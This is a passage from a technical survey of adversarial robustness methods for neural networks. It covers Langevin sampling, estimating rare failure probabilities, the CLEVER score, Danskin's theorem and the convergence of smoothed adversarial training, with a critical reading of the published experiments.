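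Nobody knows how high the barriers are in large trained networks. The dips that Mądry and colleagues found on straight lines between local maxima give only an upper limit on their height, because a curved path may avoid the dip. No temperature schedule can make the method both fast and accurate on the hard networks used in the complexity proofs, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

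Researchers often start several runs at different points and compare their averages. If the averages disagree, the runs haven't converged, but agreement is only weak evidence that they have. For example, at $\tau=0.01$, every run on the thirty copies stays near its starting maxima, yet most of the averages are fairly close to 150.

### Langevin steps in robust training

Two groups have used Langevin steps in place of PGD to train image classifiers. Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, replace the hard limit on the change with a penalty. They draw changes with density proportional to

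$$\exp\!\Big(L(\delta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|^2\Big)$$

and train the network on the average loss of these draws. On CIFAR-10 at a box radius of 8/255, they report an accuracy of 57.23% under PGD, compared with 56.8% and 56.6% for two established training methods. The difference is small, and PGD alone is a weak test.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, also start from the idea of choosing a distribution over changes. They limit how concentrated the distribution may be by bounding its mean-square density, where Piat and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best density is then

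$$\lambda(\delta)=\frac{\max\big(0,\;L(\delta)-\mu\big)}{\gamma},$$

which is zero wherever the loss is below the threshold $\mu$. As $\gamma$ goes to zero, $\mu$ rises to the maximum and the distribution concentrates on the worst changes.

The constants $\mu$ and $\gamma$ are unknown in practice, so Robey and colleagues set $\mu=0$ and aim for a density proportional to the loss. Each step adds Laplace noise to the gradient of $\ln L$ and follows the sign of the result. Without the noise, this is PGD, because taking the logarithm doesn't change the sign of the gradient.

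A density proportional to the loss favors bad inputs only very slightly. For the mean absolute value, the average loss under it is $\tfrac12+\tfrac1{6d}$, which is 0.52 for $d=8$ and 0.5002 for $d=784$. A sampler that had converged to this density would therefore produce little more than random noise. When Robey and colleagues' method finds strong changes, this is probably because a few steps with little noise behave much like gradient ascent.

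Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has an accuracy of 51.7% under 20-step PGD, compared with 48.1% for a network trained with PGD. However, their method also adjusts the weight of the ordinary loss during training. With that weight fixed, the accuracy is between 45.7% and 49.5%, and they credit the adjustment for the strong results. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Langevin noise improves the search.

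### The probability of failure

If the changes to an input come from sensor noise or weather rather than an attacker, the worst case may matter less than how often the network fails. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) proposes measuring robustness by the probability that a random change makes the network violate a stated property. Its example is a network that recognises objects in front of a self-driving car. Such a network will almost certainly fail on some inputs, and the manufacturer needs to know whether it fails rarely enough.

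The two measures can rank networks differently. A network that fails on a millionth of the perturbation set almost never fails under uniform noise, but an attacker who finds the bad region can make it fail every time. The probability of failure also depends on the distribution chosen for the perturbations, while the maximum depends only on which perturbations are allowed.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, by Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, trains networks for this second goal. It gives the changes a Gaussian distribution and proves a lower bound on the probability that the network doesn't fail. The theorem expresses the bound through a Kullback–Leibler divergence and a normalising constant, but these terms combine into the average loss under the Gaussian noise. What remains is Markov's inequality:

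$$P(\text{failure})\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[L]}{L_{\text{fail}}},$$

where $L_{\text{fail}}$ is the smallest loss at any change that makes the network fail. For cross-entropy $L_{\text{fail}}$ is at least $\ln2$, because a wrong answer means that the correct label has a probability of at most ½. An average loss of 0.07 thus guarantees a failure probability of at most about 10%.

If $L_{\text{fail}}$ is treated as fixed, improving this bound means minimising the average loss under Gaussian noise. The paper estimates the gradient of that average by drawing high-loss changes with Langevin dynamics and weighting each one in proportion to $\exp(-cL)$, with $c$ positive, which cancels the preference for high losses. The lowest-loss changes in the sample therefore get the most weight, the opposite of the smoothed maximum. The paper presents this as a way to keep the network from concentrating on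 extreme cases, and reports that the method consistently lowers the probability of failure. Lowering that probability is a reasonable goal when changes are random, but it gives no protection against an attacker who looks for the rare failures.

### Splitting a rare event into levels

Plain sampling needs about $100/P$ samples to estimate a failure probability $P$ to within 10%, or $10^{12}$ for $P=10^{-10}$. Webb and colleagues use multi-level splitting, a method from the 1950s that reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. Their score is the margin, which is positive when the network fails. With their usual settings, the method works as follows:

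1. Draw 10,000 changes from the chosen distribution and compute the margin of each.
2. Set a level that the highest tenth of the margins reach.
3. Discard the samples below the level, and copy the others at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, and reject any step that would take it below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero.

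Each full level multiplies the estimate by 0.1, and the last level multiplies it by the fraction of samples on which the network fails. Estimating a probability of $10^{-10}$ takes about ten levels and $10^8$ evaluations of the network.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a network with 6 inputs that predicts collisions between cars. Exact verifiers had already checked 500 properties of this network and shown that it violates 172. Splitting found a violation for all 172 and correctly found none for the other 328. Plain sampling with $10^{10}$ samples missed 8 of the rarest violations and took about three minutes per property, while splitting took about three seconds. On larger networks, including one for CIFAR-100 with about two million parameters, the two methods agreed wherever the failure was common enough for plain sampling to measure it.

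Splitting can also estimate the smoothed maximum. For a loss that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{L/\tau}\big]=1+\frac1\tau\int_0^\infty e^{\ell/\tau}\,P(L\ge\ell)\,d\ell,$$

so the probabilities of exceeding each level are enough to compute it at every temperature. For the mean absolute value with $d\tau=0.1$, the changes that matter fill a share of about $e^{-1.3d}$ of the box. Reaching them takes about 11 levels for 20 inputs and 440 for 784. The number of levels grows in proportion to $d$, while uniform sampling needs $5^d$ samples. The number of random steps per level has to grow too, and Webb and colleagues needed more of them for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST.

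Like Langevin dynamics, the random steps have trouble crossing barriers. Above a level of 3, the allowed inputs of the four-input network fall into four separate regions, and small steps can't move between them. Here some of the 10,000 samples are already in the right regions when the regions separate. If the best region were tiny at that point, all the samples could miss it.

When failure is impossible, the level never reaches zero, so Webb and colleagues stop once the estimate falls below a threshold and report a probability of zero. In one experiment the threshold was $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$. Even a threshold this low can miss failures that simple attacks find. For example, if a linear classifier has 784 pixels of equal weight and fails when its score moves by half of the largest possible amount, its probability of failure under uniform noise is about $10^{-141}$. The method would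 report zero, although one gradient step finds a failure. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that with an effective adversary, the distance to the closest failure may matter more than how common failures are.

### Extrapolating from the largest samples

Another approach estimates the maximum from the distribution of the largest samples. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, do this for the steepness of the network and call their robustness score CLEVER. Suppose the correct label's score exceeds a wrong label's by $m_0$ at the original input, and this difference changes by at most $S$ per unit of distance within a ball around that input. Then no change shorter than $m_0/S$ that stays in the ball can make the wrong label win. This is a theorem, but using it requires $S$, the largest gradient length in the ball, which is another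 maximum that is hard to compute.

To estimate $S$, Weng and colleagues draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points and record the largest gradient length in each batch. A classical theorem of extreme-value statistics states that the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent draws can only approach one of three families of distributions. Only one of these, the reverse Weibull family, has an upper end-point:

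$$G(y)=\exp\!\left[-\Big(\frac{a-y}{b}\Big)^{c}\right]\qquad\text{for }y<a.$$

They fit this curve to the 500 batch maxima and take the endpoint $a$ as the estimate of $S$. For nearly all the images, a statistical test didn't reject the fit.

The estimated end-point can be wrong even when the fit to the batch maxima is good. For the mean absolute value with 784 inputs, the batch maxima are close to 0.53, and extrapolating from them would typically put the end-point well below 0.7. The true maximum is 1, but it occurs at the corners, and the samples contain almost no information about them.

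Known attacks can be used to test the scores, because a score is not a valid lower bound if an attack has found a failure at a shorter distance. With Euclidean distance, this happened for 15% to 25% of the images on the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, depending on the target label, and for at most 4% on two other ImageNet networks. When the distance was the largest change to any pixel, it didn't happen on any of the three networks. Weng and colleagues note that most of the violations on Inception-v3 were small.

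Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample masks the gradient by rounding each input with a staircase function that has 255 steps per unit. The gradient is then zero at every sample, so the CLEVER score is as high as it can be, although the network is as easy to fool as before.

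The theorem behind CLEVER doesn't cover functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramps are narrow enough, all the samples still miss them. With 784 pixels and CLEVER's 512,000 samples, this happens when the ramps take up much less than one part in 400 million of each step. Ordinary rounding in a computer can have a similar effect when part of a network saturates, giving the user a high score without any warning.

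In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), Weng and colleagues respond with a way to handle input transformations that have no useful gradient. They keep the transformation when computing the output but replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and they demonstrate this on a 121-layer ImageNet network. This handles a staircase that the user knows about, for which Goodfellow had already said reasonable estimates might be possible, but not gradient masking that nobody has noticed. The score also remains an estimate.

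## Training a network on an approximate worst case

Search and sampling work on a fixed network. During training the parameters change after every batch, and each update needs a direction in $\theta$ that lowers the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem gives the gradient of the worst-case loss when the worst change is unique and the search finds it exactly. In practice the search finds a change with a high loss, but not necessarily the highest, and even if the loss is only slightly below the maximum, the gradient computed at that change can point opposite to the true one.

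### Danskin's theorem in full

Write $M(\theta)$ for the largest loss at one training example and $\Delta^*(\theta)$ for the set of changes that attain it. Suppose that the perturbation set is closed and bounded, and that the gradient of the loss in $\theta$ varies continuously with both $\theta$ and $\delta$. Then $M$ has a slope in every direction $r$, even where it has no gradient:

$$M'(\theta;r)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta^*(\theta)}\;r\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

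*Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions* (2020) states the theorem in this form. After a very small move along $r$, the worst change is one of those that had tied for worst, or very close to one, and the slope of $M$ along $r$ is the largest slope among their losses. If only one change attains the maximum, the slope is linear in $r$, so the gradient of $M$ is the gradient of the loss at that change. Averaging these gradients over the data gives the gradient of the robust objective.

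Where several changes tie, every weighted average of their gradients is a generalised gradient of $M$. A Clarke critical point is a parameter setting where zero is one of the generalised gradients. Liu and colleagues point out that when $M$ is a maximum of smooth losses, no direction from such a point lowers $M$ to first order.

The theorem requires a loss that is differentiable in $\theta$. ReLU networks don't meet this requirement, because a small change in a weight can move a neuron across its kink. None of the convergence proofs below cover ReLU networks, although some of the experiments use them.

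### A near-maximiser with the opposite gradient

Suppose only two changes are allowed, and a network with a single parameter $\theta$ has loss $\theta$ at the first and $-\theta$ at the second. (Adding a constant to both would make the losses positive without affecting the argument.) The worst-case loss is $|\theta|$, so training should move $\theta$ towards 0, where the two losses are equal.

At $\theta=0.001$ the first change is the worst. Its gradient is 1, and a gradient step of size 0.0005 lowers the worst-case loss to 0.0005. The second change has a loss only 0.002 lower, but its gradient is $-1$, so a step of the same size using that gradient raises the worst-case loss to 0.0015. A more accurate search only narrows the range of parameters where this can happen. At $\theta=10^{-6}$ the two losses differ by 0.000002, and the gradients are still opposite.

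*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that substantially suboptimal inner solutions can give misleading gradients. Liu and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small shortfall can also do this. In their example, the change is a number $z$ between $-1$ and 1, and the network has two parameters, both set to 0. The loss is 1 wherever $|z|$ is at least ½ and dips to $1-\eta$ at $z=0$, so $z=0$ falls short of the maximum by only $\eta$. The generalised gradients of the worst-case loss form the line segment from $(-1,0)$ to $(1,0)$, which contains zero, so training has already reached a critical point. But the gradient at $z=0$ is $(0,1)$, which is at distance 1 from the segment however small $\eta$ is.

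Smoothing works better on both examples. In the first, with two allowed changes, the gradient of the smoothed maximum is $\tanh(\theta/\tau)$, which has the right sign and shrinks near the tie. It is about 0.01 at $\theta=0.001$ and $\tau=0.1$. In the second, with $\eta=0.01$, the misleading second component of the sampled gradient was 0.33 at $\tau=0.01$ with 100 samples and 0.006 at $\tau=0.001$ with 1,000 samples. These small sample counts are enough because the change is one-dimensional and the worst changes fill half of its range.

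### An exact maximiser can also raise the worst-case loss

Mądry and colleagues (2017) argued, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that a small step against the loss gradient at any maximiser $\delta^*$ lowers the worst-case loss, provided the gradient is not zero. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023), Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues refute this with a counterexample showing that the step can raise the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate.

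A small example shows how. Let two changes have the losses

$$L_1=1+2\theta_1+\theta_2,\qquad L_2=1-\theta_1+\theta_2,$$

which tie at $\theta=(0,0)$. The gradients are $(2,1)$ and $(-1,1)$. A step of size $t$ against the first gradient leads to $(-2t,-t)$, where $L_1=1-5t$ but $L_2=1+t$. A step against the second leads to $(t,-t)$, where $L_2=1-2t$ but $L_1=1+t$. Both steps raise the worst-case loss from 1 to $1+t$ for every positive $t$.

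Moving along the first gradient raises the worst-case loss at a rate of 5. If that loss were differentiable there, moving the opposite way would lower it at the same rate. The corollary is wrong because the worst-case loss has a kink at a tie and can rise in both directions.

In this example, the shortest weighted average of the two gradients is $(0,1)$, and a step in the opposite direction lowers both losses by $t$. Latorre and colleagues' method, Danskin's Descent Direction, looks for such a direction by approximating the steepest descent over all the worst changes using only a finite number of them. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a version for language models and explains the underlying problem in similar terms: making a network less sensitive to one adversarial example can make it more sensitive to others near the same input.

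Exact ties are rare, but near-ties have the same effect when the steps are large. If $L_1$ starts 0.01 above $L_2$, a step of size $t$ against the gradient of $L_1$ lowers the worst-case loss when $t$ is below 0.01 and raises it when $t$ is larger.

### Why training can still make progress

Latorre and colleagues report that PGD training still performs better than their method on ReLU networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values using averages over the batch, and that current theory can't explain why. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* also finds that PGD training works well in practice, at least against the kind of change used in training.

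Part of the explanation may be that the next step often corrects a bad one. In the example, $L_2$ is the larger loss after a step against the first gradient, so the next step uses the second gradient and leads to $(-t,-2t)$, where $L_1=1-4t$ and $L_2=1-t$. The worst-case loss rises by $t$ in the first step and falls by $2t$ in the second.

A short inequality makes the point more general. Let $g$ be the gradient at a change whose loss is within $e$ of the maximum, and suppose that the gradient in $\theta$ changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. For any other parameters $\theta'$,

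$$M(\theta')\;\ge\;M(\theta)-e+g\cdot(\theta'-\theta)-\frac\beta2\|\theta'-\theta\|^2,$$

because $M(\theta')$ is at least the loss of that same change at $\theta'$. So if $\theta'$ improves on $\theta$ by more than $e+\frac\beta2\|\theta'-\theta\|^2$, then $g\cdot(\theta'-\theta)$ is negative, and a small step against $g$ moves the parameters closer to $\theta'$. The step may raise the worst-case loss for the moment, but it still approaches every nearby setting that is clearly better.

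The shortfall $e$ therefore limits how much training can improve the network. A shortfall of 0.002 does little harm over a whole training run, even though it can reverse a single gradient. A search that keeps missing a much higher peak does more harm, as in training on the false maximum of the four-input network.

### Descent with an exact inner oracle

Piat and colleagues prove convergence for three training procedures. The first assumes an oracle, a procedure that always returns an exact worst change:

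1. Draw a random batch of training examples.
2. For each example, ask the oracle for a worst change $\delta^*$.
3. Average the gradients $\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t,x+\delta^*,y)$ over the batch to get $g_t$.
4. Set $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha_tg_t$ and repeat.

With probability one, the robust objective converges and every limit point of the parameters is a critical point, provided three conditions hold. The step sizes $\alpha_t$ must add up to infinity but shrink faster than $1/\ln t$, as $1/\sqrt t$ does. The parameters must stay bounded. The loss must belong to a broad class of functions that can't oscillate infinitely often within a bounded region, a condition that commonly used networks and losses satisfy.

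When several changes tie for the worst, the oracle may return any of them. This permits the bad steps in Latorre and colleagues' counterexample, but the theorem still holds because their effect disappears as the steps shrink. The theorem doesn't cover an oracle that returns a local maximum instead of a global one. Replacing the oracle with PGD gives the usual robust training method but loses the guarantee.

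### Smoothed descent with fixed settings

The second procedure replaces the oracle with the smoothed maximum and a Monte Carlo estimate:

1. Before training, choose a temperature $\tau$ and draw $N$ changes $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N$ uniformly from the perturbation set.
2. Draw a random batch of training examples.
3. For each example, compute the loss $L_k$ at every $\delta_k$ and the weights

$$w_k=\frac{\exp(L_k/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(L_j/\tau)}.$$

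4. Average $\sum_kw_k\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t,x+\delta_k,y)$ over the batch, take a step against the result, and return to step 2.

Piat and colleagues first prove that the parameters approach critical points of the smoothed objective computed from these $N$ changes. They assume the same step sizes and bounded parameters as before, and a gradient that changes at a bounded rate in $\theta$. They then prove that, with high probability, the robust objective has a generalised gradient at such points whose length is at most a stated error, which bounds how far the points are from being critical for that objective. Strictly, this gradient is an average over the data of generalised gradients for each example.

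That error has two main parts. The smoothing part vanishes as $\tau$ falls, but Piat and colleagues have no general rate for it. The leading term of the sampling part is about

$$4G\,e^{\Delta_L/\tau}\sqrt{\frac{2P\ln N}{N}},$$

where $G$ bounds the length of the loss gradient, $\Delta_L$ is the range of the loss and $P$ is the number of parameters. The number of parameters enters because training chooses the parameters after the samples are drawn, so the bound has to hold for all parameters at once.

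In their experiment the network has $P = 44{,}000$ parameters and $N$ is 500,000, so this term is at least $6G$ at any temperature. Two averages of gradients of length at most $G$ can differ by at most $2G$, so the bound gives no information about the trained network. With this many parameters, $N$ would have to exceed about five million for the bound to be informative, even at a very high temperature.

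### Smoothed descent with changing settings

In the third procedure, the temperature falls and the number of samples grows during training:

1. Choose a closed, bounded and convex set $\Theta$ of allowed parameters.
2. At step $t$, draw a batch of training examples and $N_t$ fresh random changes.
3. Compute the weighted gradient as before, with temperature $\tau_t$.
4. Take a step against it, and return to the nearest point of $\Theta$.

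The step sizes must have an infinite sum and their squares a finite sum, so $1/t$ works but $1/\sqrt t$ does not. The temperature must go to zero, and so must $e^{\Delta_L/\tau_t}/\sqrt{N_t}$. Under these conditions, with probability one, every limit point is a critical point of the robust objective restricted to $\Theta$.

A safe schedule for $\tau_t$ and $N_t$ depends on the range of the loss. That range depends on the parameters reached during training, which in turn depend on the schedule. Fixing the set $\Theta$ in advance removes this circularity because it fixes the range.

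Only this procedure reaches critical points of the robust objective without solving the inner maximisation, but it needs a very large number of samples. If the loss has a range of 1 and $\tau_t=1/\ln t$, then $N_t$ must grow faster than $t^2$. At the millionth step, the temperature is 0.07 and each training example needs more than $10^{12}$ changes, or more than $10^{24}$ if the range is 2. These counts don't depend directly on the number of inputs, but more inputs require a lower temperature.

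A critical point may also be a poor network. One example is a network whose weights are all zero and whose output constants reproduce the frequencies of the labels. With the activation function used by Piat and colleagues, every hidden neuron outputs 0, so no small change to a single layer's weights improves the average loss, and the output constants are already optimal. The network gives the same answer for every input, so every allowed change to the input is a worst case. This makes the network a critical point of the robust objective. Random training steps are unlikely to end there, but the theorem doesn't exclude it.

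### Rates for the log-mean-exp method

Liu and colleagues use the same smoothed maximum, which they call log-mean-exp, in a method named stochastic smoothing proximal gradient (SSPG). Each step draws a batch of data, estimates the gradient of the smoothed maximum for each example, and updates the parameters. The temperature can stay fixed or fall. Liu and colleagues also bound the number of steps, whereas Piat and colleagues' theorems describe the limit.

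SSPG needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-3}$ steps and $\epsilon^{-5}$ training examples to reach a point where the smoothed objective has a gradient of length at most $\epsilon$ at a temperature of at most $\epsilon$. At temperature $\tau$ the smoothed gradient can change at a rate of order $1/\tau$, so the step size must be of order $\tau$. A step from a point where the gradient has length $\epsilon$ then lowers the objective by about $\tau\epsilon^2$, which is $\epsilon^3$ when $\tau=\epsilon$, so about $\epsilon^{-3}$ steps are needed. Each step uses about $\epsilon^{-2}$ examples to keep the noise down.

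For the robust objective itself, Liu and colleagues use a condition called Goldstein stationarity, which requires some average of generalised gradients at parameters within a small distance of $\theta$ to be short. If the distance and the length are both of order $\epsilon$, the temperature must fall to about $\epsilon^2$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this takes about $\epsilon^{-4}$ steps and $\epsilon^{-6}$ examples, or $10^8$ steps and $10^{12}$ examples for $\epsilon=0.01$. The smoothing error is also proportional to the number of inputs $d$, so the temperature must be lower by a further factor of about $d$, which raises the number of steps by the same factor.

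These counts exclude the work of estimating the inner gradient. The theorem assumes that the mean squared error of each estimate is below a stated limit. Piat and colleagues prove such a bound for uniform sampling, but the computation required grows exponentially in $1/\tau$. Liu and colleagues give a construction that needs less computation under what they call a flat-maximum condition. This condition requires the changes whose loss is within $\tau$ of the maximum to fill at least a fraction $c\tau$ of the perturbation set, for some fixed $c > 0$. About $1/\tau$ samples are then enough for a fixed accuracy.

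For a smooth, isolated maximum inside the perturbation set, the share of the set where the loss is within $\tau$ of its maximum is of order $\tau^{d/2}$, so the condition holds only for networks with one or two inputs. Liu and colleagues also cover this case, but the number of samples becomes $\tau^{-d/2}$. At $\tau=0.1$ that is $10^4$ for 8 inputs and $10^{1536}$ for a CIFAR-10 image. The construction also requires independent uniform samples from the set of nearly worst changes. Drawing them requires already knowing the largest loss and where the losses near it occur. Liu and colleagues suggest Langevin sampling as an alternative, but they say it lacks established guarantees for losses that are neither smooth nor concave in the change.

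### A finite list of candidates

Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods*, replace the perturbation set with a short list. For each MNIST image they run ten targeted searches of ten steps each, one for every digit $j$. (The search aimed at the correct label returns the original image.) Training then minimises the largest of the ten losses, written as

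$$\max_{t}\;\sum_{j=0}^{9}t_j\,L(\theta,\hat x_j,y)\qquad\text{with } t_j\ge0,\quad\sum_jt_j=1,$$

where $\hat x_j$ is the result of the search for digit $j$. The sum is linear in the weights $t_j$, so this inner problem has no false maxima.

The theory adds a small quadratic penalty on the weights, which makes the best weights unique and smooths the kinks in the worst-case loss. For the two losses $\theta$ and $-\theta$, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ centred on equal weights turns $|\theta|$ into $\theta^2/\lambda$ near zero. With the penalty, Nouiehed and colleagues need on the order of $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ gradient computations, up to logarithmic factors, to reach a point where neither $\theta$ nor the weights can improve by more than $\epsilon$ to first order. The theorem concerns the ten weights, so the dimension of the image doesn't affect this exponent. The theorem doesn't guarantee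 that the list contains the worst change.

They also prove a faster rate, about $\epsilon^{-2}$, when the inner problem has no constraints and satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. This condition requires the squared norm of the gradient to be at least a fixed positive multiple of the gap between the current value and the maximum, so every stationary point is a global maximum. The loss gradient at any maximiser is then the gradient of the worst-case loss, even if several changes attain the maximum. The four-input network fails the condition at its false maxima, and limiting changes to a perturbation set violates the requirement that the inner problem have no constraints.

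On MNIST, Nouiehed and colleagues compare their network with one trained by PGD and two trained by TRADES. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the last three columns measured under 40 steps of PGD.

| Training method and radius | No change | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.3 | Radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 0.35 | 98.58 | 94.64 | 91.41 | 78.67 |
| TRADES, 0.35 | 97.37 | 94.41 | 92.69 | 85.74 |
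| TRADES, 0.40 | 97.21 | 95.01 | 94.36 | 94.11 |
| Ten candidates, 0.40 | 98.20 | 96.00 | 95.17 | 94.22 |

At radius 0.4, the large lead over PGD training is partly due to the PGD network's smaller training radius. Against TRADES at the same training radius, the lead is 0.1 to 1 percentage point. The attack was also weak at the largest radius, because its 40 steps of 0.01 cover only half the width of the box.

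Nouiehed and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't match their theory. The network uses ReLUs, the candidates depend on its parameters through a non-smooth projection, and they left out the penalty because its best value was almost zero. Without the penalty, maximizing the weighted sum puts all the weight on the worst candidate, so the method amounts to PGD training on the worst of ten candidates. This is a sensible way to miss fewer maxima, but it requires nine searches per image.

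Another experiment fits the theory better because its inner problem is a choice among three losses. They trained a network on three kinds of clothing from Fashion-MNIST and minimised the largest of the three average losses. Averaged over 50 runs, ordinary training correctly classified 659 of the 1,000 test images in the worst category. Minimising the largest loss raised this to 750, and the penalty raised it to 756. With the Adam optimiser and small batches, the corresponding figures were 683, 712 and 734.

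### The Avila experiment

Piat and colleagues tested their second procedure on the Avila dataset, which describes pages of a twelfth-century Latin Bible by 8 layout features. The task is to identify which of 12 copyists wrote a page. They chose this dataset partly because sampling is computationally feasible with only 8 inputs. The network has two hidden layers of 200 neurons. Its activation function, ELU, is smooth, so the network meets the conditions of the proofs.

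The experiments compared smoothed training with ordinary training and PGD training for a range of box radii, with at least 50 random initialisations for each. Smoothed training used $\tau=0.0001$ and 500,000 random changes. In a separate test at radius 0.05, the robust loss, estimated from a million random changes, fell as the temperature decreased and the number of samples increased.

The two robust methods performed similarly. Smoothed training was somewhat more accurate on unchanged pages at moderate radii, and PGD training was slightly more accurate under a PGD attack. The two methods had similar accuracy on the worst of many random changes and similar upper bounds on how quickly the network's output can change. These bounds fell for both methods as the radius grew.

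Both methods also lost accuracy on unchanged pages as the radius grew. At radius 0.3 the networks assigned many pages by six other copyists to copyist A, who wrote 41% of the pages. Piat and colleagues say this happened because pages by different copyists lie within each other's perturbation sets. Copyist B wrote only five of the pages, but they are far enough from the rest for the networks to distinguish them.

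At these settings, smoothed training is effectively random search, so the experiment mainly compares random search with gradient search. It suggests that half a million random points are about as good as PGD for 8 inputs. It doesn't show how robust either network is, because each test resembles the search used by one of the training methods.

At radius 0.3, PGD training took 47 minutes and smoothed training took 11 hours on the same graphics processor, with the same number of updates. Smoothed training took only 14 times longer, although each update evaluates half a million changes to each example. Piat and colleagues explain that the processor can evaluate these changes in parallel, while the steps of PGD must run one after another. With a larger network, the processor could evaluate fewer changes at once, and they name high-dimensional inputs and large networks as the main limitation of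 smoothed training.

### Eight points around a gradient-ascent solution

Liu and colleagues experiment with much larger networks but use few samples. For each training example, they run gradient ascent, add normally distributed noise to the result to get a set of points, and compute the exponential average over those points. The set has 32 points in two of the tests and 8 in the others.

The theory concerns an average over the whole perturbation set. Points drawn around one local maximum don't estimate that average without a correction for how they were drawn, and they contain little information about distant maxima. The experiments instead test PGD-style training with some local averaging.

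The first test is an inventory problem in which only demand is uncertain. Over five simulated datasets, SSPG reached a lower worst-case cost than GDMax, which trains on the single point that gradient ascent finds, and SDRO, which minimises the Sinkhorn objective with a fixed entropy term.

The remaining tests use three small regression datasets (Space GA, MG and BodyFat) and two image datasets. The first three rows of the table and the two image tests limit the average distance the data move, and the "box" rows use a box of radius 0.25. The regression figures are errors, so lower is better, and the image figures are accuracies in per cent.

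| Test | Points | SSPG | GDMax | SDRO | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space GA, root mean square error | 32 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.50 | – | – |
| MG, root mean square error | 32 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.24 | – | – |
| BodyFat, root mean square error | 32 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 | – | – |
| Space GA, box, mean squared error | 8 | 0.214 | 1.173 | 0.214 | 0.231 | 0.212 |
| MG, box, mean squared error | 8 | 0.351 | 1.036 | 0.351 | 0.362 | 0.344 |
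| BodyFat, box, mean squared error | 8 | 0.043 | 0.785 | 0.043 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Fashion-MNIST, accuracy | 8 | 93.09 | 92.64 | 92.85 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 8 | 86.64 | 86.41 | 86.68 | – | – |

When the perturbation set is a box, PGD training has the lowest error on all three datasets, though its lead over SSPG is far smaller than the variation between runs. Liu and colleagues say this is expected, because PGD is designed for this kind of perturbation set while SSPG covers a wider class of problems.

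GDMax's results on the box tests are suspicious. As described, it trains on a point found by 20 steps of gradient ascent, just as PGD does, yet its error is 3 to 19 times PGD's. The data are standardised, so always predicting the mean would give an error of about 1. GDMax apparently failed to train on at least two of the datasets, so it is a poor baseline there.

SSPG was much faster than SDRO. It took 37 seconds on Space GA with the box, compared with 289 for SDRO, and 4.2 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 13.4. The extra time may come mostly from tuning, since SDRO took about 8 times as long as SSPG in the regression tests, where it was tuned over nine combinations of settings, and between 3 and 4 times as long in the image tests, where it was tuned over four.

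In all the regression and image tests, Liu and colleagues evaluated the networks on test data with random Laplace noise rather than on worst-case inputs. The noise scale was proportional to the length of the input. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, the stated noise is only about one of the 255 brightness steps per pixel, and for Fashion-MNIST about seven. An accuracy of 86.64% under such noise can't be compared with the accuracies of around 50% that robust CIFAR-10 networks reach under PGD. The image tests also didn't include an ordinarily trained network, so we can't tell from them whether robust training helped. In the regression tests, the stated noise in each feature is about twice the length of the whole input, which is hard to reconcile with errors as small as 0.05.

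### Choosing a training method

On current evidence, PGD training is the default for networks with more than a few inputs. The smoothed methods have better convergence proofs, but no published experiment here runs them at settings where the proofs give a useful bound. The table lists reasonable choices.

| Problem and budget | Guarantee needed | Choice | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model with any number of inputs | Exact worst case | Minimise the closed formula for the largest loss | Applies only to linear scores |
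| Short list of allowed changes | Convergence to critical points | Try every change and train on the worst | Requires a smooth network |
| Two or three inputs, small ReLU network | Exact worst case at each update | Search every linear region | The convergence theorem doesn't cover ReLUs |
| Up to about 8 inputs, very large budget | Convergence to critical points | Smoothed descent with falling $\tau$ and growing $N$ | Samples grow exponentially in $1/\tau$ |
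| About 8 inputs, ordinary budget | None | PGD training, or random search if parallel computing is cheap | Random search took 14 times as long on Avila |
| Hundreds of inputs or more, small budget | None | PGD training with random starts | May keep missing the same maxima |
| Hundreds of inputs or more, larger budget | None | Train on the worst of several targeted searches | One search per wrong label |
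| Any network that a verifier can handle | Proof for the finished network | PGD training, then an exact verifier | The proof covers only the inputs checked |
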